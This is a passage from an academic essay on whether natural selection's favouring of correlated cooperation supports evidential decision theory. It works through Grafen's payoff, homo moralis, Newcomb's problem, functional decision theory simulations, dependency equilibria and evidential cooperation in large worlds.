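Both errors come from the bonus. A player who defects against a cooperator destroys the bonus for both, which lowers the inclusive payoff by d × (1 + r), but a rare defector in a population of cooperators loses only its own bonus, d. A player who cooperates with a defector creates no bonus, so the inclusive payoff includes none. But rare cooperators sometimes meet each other and collect it.

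Okasha and Martens found that a payoff suggested in 1979 by the biologist Alan Grafen avoids these errors:

G(i, j) = r × u(i, i) + (1 − r) × u(i, j)

Here u(i, j) is the player's own payoff from doing i when the partner does j. The formula averages what the player would get if the partner had made the same choice with what the player gets from the partner's actual choice. With Max and Moritz's payoffs, it gives the same limits as selection:

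| | Mutual cooperation is stable | Mutual defection is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | r above 1/4 | r below 2/3 |
| Own payoff plus r times the partner's | r above 1/9 | every r |
| Grafen's payoff | r above 1/4 | r below 2/3 |

Grafen's payoff also gives the correct tipping point. At r = 0.5, the population tips at 60% cooperators, and the game with Grafen's payoff has an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability 0.6. With the inclusive payoff, that probability is 0.53.

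Hamilton's rule can still hold when payoffs are non-additive if b and c are average effects, estimated by regression across the population, but these averages change as the population does. With Max and Moritz's payoffs and r = 0.5, the benefit is 0.65 and the cost 0.35 when half the population cooperates, so cooperation declines. When 70% cooperate, the benefit is 0.68 and the cost 0.32, so it spreads. Okasha and Martens refuse to define an organism's goal in terms of these averages, because a goal that may change with every generation would make the heuristic trivial. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, is more permissive, and notes that theories of human choice already let probabilities and missed alternatives affect how much an outcome is worth. That may be true of people, but Okasha and Martens's restriction seems right here, since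 almost any behavior would fit a goal that could change freely.

### Evidential reasoning inside the payoffs

Grafen's payoff succeeds because it is Jeffrey's expectation in another form. In the standard pairing model, where p is the share of cooperators, the fitness of strategy i is

r × u(i, i) + (1 − r) × [p × u(i, C) + (1 − p) × u(i, D)]

This is Jeffrey's formula applied to selfish payoffs. It is also Savage's formula applied to Grafen's payoffs, with the plain population shares p and 1 − p as weights. Paternotte shows that the equality holds in every two-player, two-act game.

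So a causal reasoner needs peculiar values to get non-additive games right. It never treats its own act as evidence about its partner, but it cares about what would happen if the partner acted the same way. It gives this possibility exactly the weight that the evidence would have had, so the conditional probabilities are part of its values rather than its beliefs.

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, arrived at the same formula by letting preferences evolve instead of strategies. In their model, individuals choose what they prefer without knowing their partners' preferences, and their payoffs determine how well their type reproduces. Individuals with similar preferences tend to meet, which is called assortment. The type that resists invasion, which Alger and Weibull call homo moralis, puts some weight on its own payoff and the rest on the payoff it would get if everybody acted as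 it does. An individual that puts all the weight on its own payoff is purely selfish, while one that puts it all on the shared act follows Kant's imperative, as Skyrms's organisms do under perfect correlation. The stable weight on the Kantian part equals the degree of assortment. A population with that weight already does what would be best for a rare mutant that sometimes meets its own kind, so mutants can't improve on it. For Max and Moritz's payoffs, Alger and Weibull's formulas again give the limits 1/4 and 2/3.

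Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a gap in the theorem. In their counterexample, players choose how much effort to make, and homo moralis always chooses 1.5. A mutant that randomizes between 1.45 and 1.55 can invade because it can earn 3.7512, compared with 3.75 for homo moralis. Akdeniz and colleagues repair the theorem by limiting which mutants can arise. They also show that if players may randomize in equilibrium, any stable preference produces the same behavior as ordinary altruism that weights the partner's payoff by r. The inclusive payoff still fails in Max and Moritz's game, because altruists there can also settle on behavior that selection would eliminate, such as mutual cooperation at r = 0.2.

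### Changing correlation and local competition

All these matches between selection and choice assume that r stays constant while the population evolves, but in Skyrms's recognition model r rises as cooperators become common. An organism with Grafen's payoff would then need a goal that grew more Kantian with each generation, which Okasha and Martens rule out. In the evidential description, the payoffs stay fixed and only the conditional probabilities change, as an agent's beliefs should when the facts change. This is the best reason to prefer the evidential description, though the advantage is modest, since those probabilities are just the pairing proportions that the biologist has already measured.

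It is less clear whether having more than two acts causes problems. Paternotte offers a counterexample to Grafen's payoff in which strong cooperators carry two copies of a cooperative gene, weak cooperators carry one and defectors carry none. Strong cooperation is always an equilibrium with Grafen's payoff, but Paternotte takes its evolutionary stability to depend on r. Yet by Paternotte's formulas, strong cooperators are fitter than both other types whenever the gene's frequency is above one half, even if r is zero. They can therefore resist invasion once established, as the equilibrium predicts, and r affects only how common the gene must be before they have the advantage.

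Local competition is a more serious problem. In a population divided into patches of ten adults, where one adult per patch dies at a time and a tenth of the offspring migrate, relatedness within a patch is about 0.47 if all types are equally fit. This figure follows from a formula in Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* But the offspring who stay at home also compete with their relatives for a few breeding places, so helping a neighbor can mean displacing kin. Lehmann and colleagues found no simple goal that individuals in such populations always appear to pursue. When selection is weak, individuals behave as if they combined selfishness, Kantian morality and a wish to do better than their neighbors. An evidential reasoner who considered only its own payoffs from the game would miss this competition, because those payoffs don't include the breeding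 places that its relatives lose.

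## Does the result support cooperating in a Newcomb-like problem?

If natural selection ranks strategies by Jeffrey's formula, it is tempting to conclude that people should rank their acts by it too. The argument goes like this:

1. When pairing is correlated strongly enough, cooperators have more offspring than defectors.
2. A cooperator's fitness is the expected payoff that Jeffrey's formula assigns to cooperating.
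3. So evidential reasoners do better than causal reasoners.
4. So it is rational to reason evidentially, and to cooperate with a near-copy in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Skyrms argued only for the first two claims and did not defend evidential choice. He held that ideas that cause trouble as advice to a rational agent can make good sense for populations. An agent who cooperates because of Jeffrey's formula may be mistaking a symptom for a cause. This problem doesn't arise for a population, because its pairing proportions determine who gets which payoffs, whatever caused the pairing.

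The third claim goes beyond the model. Skyrms's cooperators inherit an act, not a way of reasoning, and a causal reasoner with enough concern for its partner would often cooperate too. Even if the cooperators were evidential reasoners and the defectors causal ones, the inference from the cooperators' success to their rationality would still need a defense.

### What one cooperator would gain by switching

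In the same evenly split population, each type meets its own kind 90% of the time. If one individual changes its act after meeting its partner, while the partner's act stays the same, the averages are the ones from Max's ratifiability test.

| | With a cooperator's usual partners | With a defector's usual partners |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Defect | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Selection favors the type with the higher average payoff, and cooperators average 0.81 while defectors average 0.64. A causal decision theorist instead compares the two payoffs in a single column, because an individual whose partner is already settled can choose only between those. Defecting has the higher payoff in both columns. The cooperators' lead of 0.17 comes entirely from their partners. An organism that defects would gain 0.32 from having a cooperator's partners instead of a defector's, and would then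 lose 0.15 by cooperating with them.

Selection would also favor a switch to defection if offspring could inherit it without losing a cooperator's usual partners. A mutant that defected but kept those partners would average a payoff of 0.96 and displace the cooperators. Skyrms's pairing rules exclude such a mutant because they pair any individual that defects as a defector.

An evidentialist can reply that the better-rewarded type's success is evidence that its way of reasoning is better. This is known as the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument in debates about Newcomb's problem. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calculates that if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Topper thinks we should adopt whichever theory best gets agents what they want.

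Causalists answer that the two groups never had the same opportunities. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. People who take one box usually find a million in it, and people who take both usually find the opaque box empty. Likewise, cooperators usually face other cooperators. Wells then poses a different problem in which a "Why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against evidential decision theory, and considers that argument sound.

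The causalist answer to the evolutionary argument seems right. Reproductive success measures the combined effect of an organism's act and its partners, so it can't show that the act was the better choice. But this answer doesn't refute evidential decision theory. Evidentialists don't accept that the partner's act should be held fixed, so they won't judge a decision by a comparison within one column. Both sides can accept every number in the table, and more data about populations wouldn't change either side's view.

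### Choosing a disposition before pairing

The partner's act is fixed only if the choice comes too late to affect it. Suppose an agent could choose a lasting disposition before pairing, and others picked their partners by disposition. Becoming a cooperator would then cause the agent to have better partners. With the same figures as before, a causal reasoner would compare 0.81 with 0.64 and choose to become a cooperator.

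Topper uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to make a similar point. A traveler stranded in the desert will probably die without a lift, a loss that Topper values at $1,000,000. A driver offers him a lift in return for $1,000 when they reach town, but can tell with 70% accuracy whether he will pay. Someone disposed to pay has an expected loss of $300,700, and someone disposed to refuse has an expected loss of $700,000. A causal reasoner in the desert would therefore give up a lot for a way to bind himself to paying, but if nothing binds him, he will keep the $1,000 once he reaches town.

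Whether this brings causal reasoning and selection together depends on where the correlation comes from. Becoming a cooperator brings better partners if cooperators find each other by recognition, but not if relatives meet because they live together. A sibling's strategy comes from the parent and would stay the same even if one could choose a different strategy for oneself. In that case, a causal reasoner would choose to be a defector even before pairing. Under selection, however, two populations with the same pairing proportions evolve in the same way, whether kinship or recognition produced those proportions.

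Having a good reason to acquire a disposition is also different from having a good reason to act on it later. A causal theorist can accept that people benefit from being disposed to keep the promise, and still hold that keeping it is irrational once the driver has gone.

### A simulated contest between decision theories

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, tries to close this gap. Its agents ask what would happen if their decision procedure gave a certain answer everywhere it is used. They cooperate with an exact copy of themselves because the copy must reach the same answer. In Fisher's smoking case they agree with the causal theorist, because a gene is not the output of anyone's decision procedure. So even if evolution did vindicate cooperating with copies, this wouldn't single out Jeffrey's formula.

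Topper tested functional decision theory in a simulated population of 10,000 agents. They played a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always defected, a third always cooperated, and a third used functional decision theory. The agents that always defected represented causal reasoners. Topper left out evidential decision theory because of its problems and unpopularity.

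Agents were paired at random, but before playing, each received a signal of its partner's type that was right 90% of the time. Functional agents worked out that they should cooperate when the signal indicated another functional agent and otherwise defect. In the first generation, this gave them an expected payoff of 6.8, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. Each generation played 100 rounds, after which 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed to a random type. After 750 generations, the functional agents dominated.

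They also came to dominate with six random sets of payoffs, and after starting as a small minority among causal agents. When the signal's accuracy was 0.6 or below, they never found cooperation worthwhile and defected, but at about 0.65 they eventually took over. Their rise from a small minority also depended on mutation. When Topper turned it off in that run, causal agents kept their majority of about nine to one.

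The result depends heavily on what Topper built into the agents. Two functional agents that receive the same signal are programmed to act alike, and they rely on this when they calculate what cooperating is worth. An evidential agent with the same beliefs would get the same numbers and make the same choices, so the contest can't be used to distinguish the two theories. The winners also don't need a theory of rationality, since a simple rule to cooperate with whoever looks like one's own type would produce the same behavior.

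The signal also reliably indicates an agent's type, and no type can fake it. Suppose a mutant always defected but gave off the signal of a functional agent. In a population of functional agents, each averages 6.7, since they sometimes misread each other. The mutant would average 9.4, because nine in ten partners would cooperate with it. Topper's setup excludes this mutant, just as Skyrms's pairing rules exclude a defector who gets the partners a cooperator would get.

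This model differs from Skyrms's because pairing is random. Each type's fitness is therefore a Savage average, weighted by population shares instead of conditional pairing proportions. A rule for responding to partners spreads, as with tit for tat, and the cooperation it produces is conditional. The simulation shows that being recognizable as a conditional cooperator can be advantageous, which a causal theorist has no reason to deny.

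### Correlated signals and entangled beliefs

If evolutionary success can't justify evidential reasoning, perhaps game theory can still allow rational players to cooperate by letting their acts be correlated. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, introduced in 1974, is one way to do this. The players agree on probabilities for each combination of acts, a random device picks a combination, and each player learns only his own part. The agreement is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by departing from his part.

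This doesn't help Max and Moritz. Suppose the device uses the probabilities in Max's original table. When it tells Max to cooperate, it has probably told Moritz the same, so Max can raise his expected payoff from 0.81 to 0.96 by disobeying. Since defecting is better whatever Moritz has been told, the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect.

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, changed the standard of comparison. A joint probability distribution over the players' acts is a dependency equilibrium if every act a that has positive probability satisfies

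Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

for every alternative a′, and likewise for the other player. Here b runs over the other player's acts. Each side of the inequality is a Jeffrey score, so a player who considers departing from an act also revises what he expects of his partner.

Max's table isn't a dependency equilibrium, because it gives defecting a probability of 0.5 even though defecting scores 0.64 and cooperating scores 0.81. It would be one if the players matched with probability 10/13, since both acts would then score about 0.69. Joint cooperation with probability 1 also qualifies, but defecting then has probability zero, so its expected score can't be calculated directly. Spohn therefore approaches certainty through a series of distributions that give every combination of acts some small probability. If a lone defection becomes unlikely much faster than a joint one, a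 player who supposes that he defects must expect his partner to defect too, and in the limit defecting scores 0.6 and cooperating scores 0.9.

So joint cooperation depends on beliefs about an act nobody expects, and the players could just as easily hold other beliefs. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, since Spohn's definition admits every Nash equilibrium. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) points out that this no longer holds under a slightly stricter treatment of acts with zero probability. In either case, cooperation is consistent with evidential reasoning, but the concept doesn't determine which beliefs Max should have about Moritz.

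Spohn had the idea 24 years before the 2007 paper but set it aside, doubting that it made sense. Two acts that depend on each other look like a causal loop. Spohn later answered that they can have a common cause in the beliefs and desires that make up the players' decision situations. In a later paper with the same main title, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus therefore keep the assumption that neither choice causes the other and drop only the assumption that the choices are probabilistically independent.

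This removes the loop but doesn't answer the causalist's objection. Spohn allows that the players are free to break the entanglement, and that they defect if they do. If Max can break it while Moritz keeps cooperating, Max's payoff rises from 0.9 to 1. Spohn thinks a richer model that includes the agent's decision situation among the causes can justify keeping the entanglement, but the 2007 paper only sketches that defense.

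Evidential reasoning can also be combined with Aumann's signals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which is about agents that learn alongside each other, adds a correlating device to its own equilibrium concept and shows that the result covers Spohn's dependency equilibria. Max and Moritz therefore fail to cooperate in Aumann's version because of how they evaluate a departure, not because of the signals.

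### Cooperating with partners out of reach

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses dependency equilibria to model a proposal for cooperating with distant agents. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who think much as we do but value different things, in places we can never affect. On the evidential view, a person who helps promote their values gains evidence that they are promoting hers. Treutlein rejects correlated equilibrium here because it doesn't account for what deviating from the equilibrium would reveal about the others.

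In one of Treutlein's examples, each player belongs to one of two types with equal probability. Cooperating gives 2 to every player, while defecting gives 3 to every player of the defector's own type and nothing to the other type. Players of the same type always act alike. With two players, even if the two types' choices are also perfectly correlated, cooperating has an expected value of 4 and defecting 4.5, so defecting is better.

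It can succeed in a larger group. A player who cooperates gives up 1 directly, and also expects to lose 1 from every other player of her own type, since they will cooperate too. In return she expects to gain 2 from every player of the other type. With perfect correlation the gains exceed the losses once there are more than three players. With ten, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 16.5. (Treutlein's figures of 22 and 18 count ten other players.)

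Treutlein also generalizes a result of Spohn's, showing that any outcome at least as good for everyone as an ordinary equilibrium without correlation is a dependency equilibrium. Many different compromises therefore qualify. Dependency equilibria also require all players to share the same beliefs about how their acts are connected, which Treutlein considers too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation could produce those beliefs.

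Skyrms's result gives very little support to cooperating with distant agents who can't affect us. We can't count how often they act as we do, the way a biologist can count how often cooperators meet each other. More importantly, their cooperation can't increase the number of our offspring, so selection can't favor our being like them. The case for cooperating with them has to rest on evidential decision theory itself.

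### Does self-knowledge remove the correlation?

Even an evidential reasoner will cooperate only if her act is still evidence about her partner when she chooses. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational person's act wouldn't be. Huttegger explains the idea with an imaginary tickle, which you feel in your little finger exactly when Newcomb's predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have noticed whether you feel the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the money.

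Real predictors don't cause tickles, but Eells thought that every sophisticated agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires serves as a substitute. Jeffrey's test of ratifiability relies on the same idea. Skyrms objected to both, arguing that an agent can get stuck while she still sees a correlation.

Eells answered that agents also feel some urgency to act, which pushes them out of indecision. Huttegger thinks this changes the theory too much, because a wish to decide quickly is a preference that doesn't appear in the decision problem. Huttegger's own model leads to taking both boxes without this preference.

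For this to happen, the correlation only has to weaken enough for the causal answer to come out ahead. This is fairly easy in Max's case, since his estimate of the probability that Moritz will match him only has to fall from 0.9 to below the threshold of 0.77. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, the estimate would have to fall almost to one half.

Huttegger says that an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. If she thinks something else also influences her, a predictor may know more about her choice than she can learn by reflection, and her act remains evidence of the prediction despite her self-knowledge. Lewis had objected that decision theory should advise such partly rational people too. Huttegger replies that we should compare theories by how each guides an agent who can follow it.

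Skyrms's organisms don't go through any such reflection. Their strategies are fixed at birth, and nothing they learn can weaken the correlation before they act. People who inherited a tendency to cooperate with their relatives can reflect before they act. If the tendency works through sympathy, a woman who knows how much sympathy she feels already has whatever evidence it gives about her brother, so she learns nothing more about him by helping him. If the tendency bypasses her beliefs and desires, her act still gives her evidence about him, but by Huttegger's standard she isn't acting with integrity.
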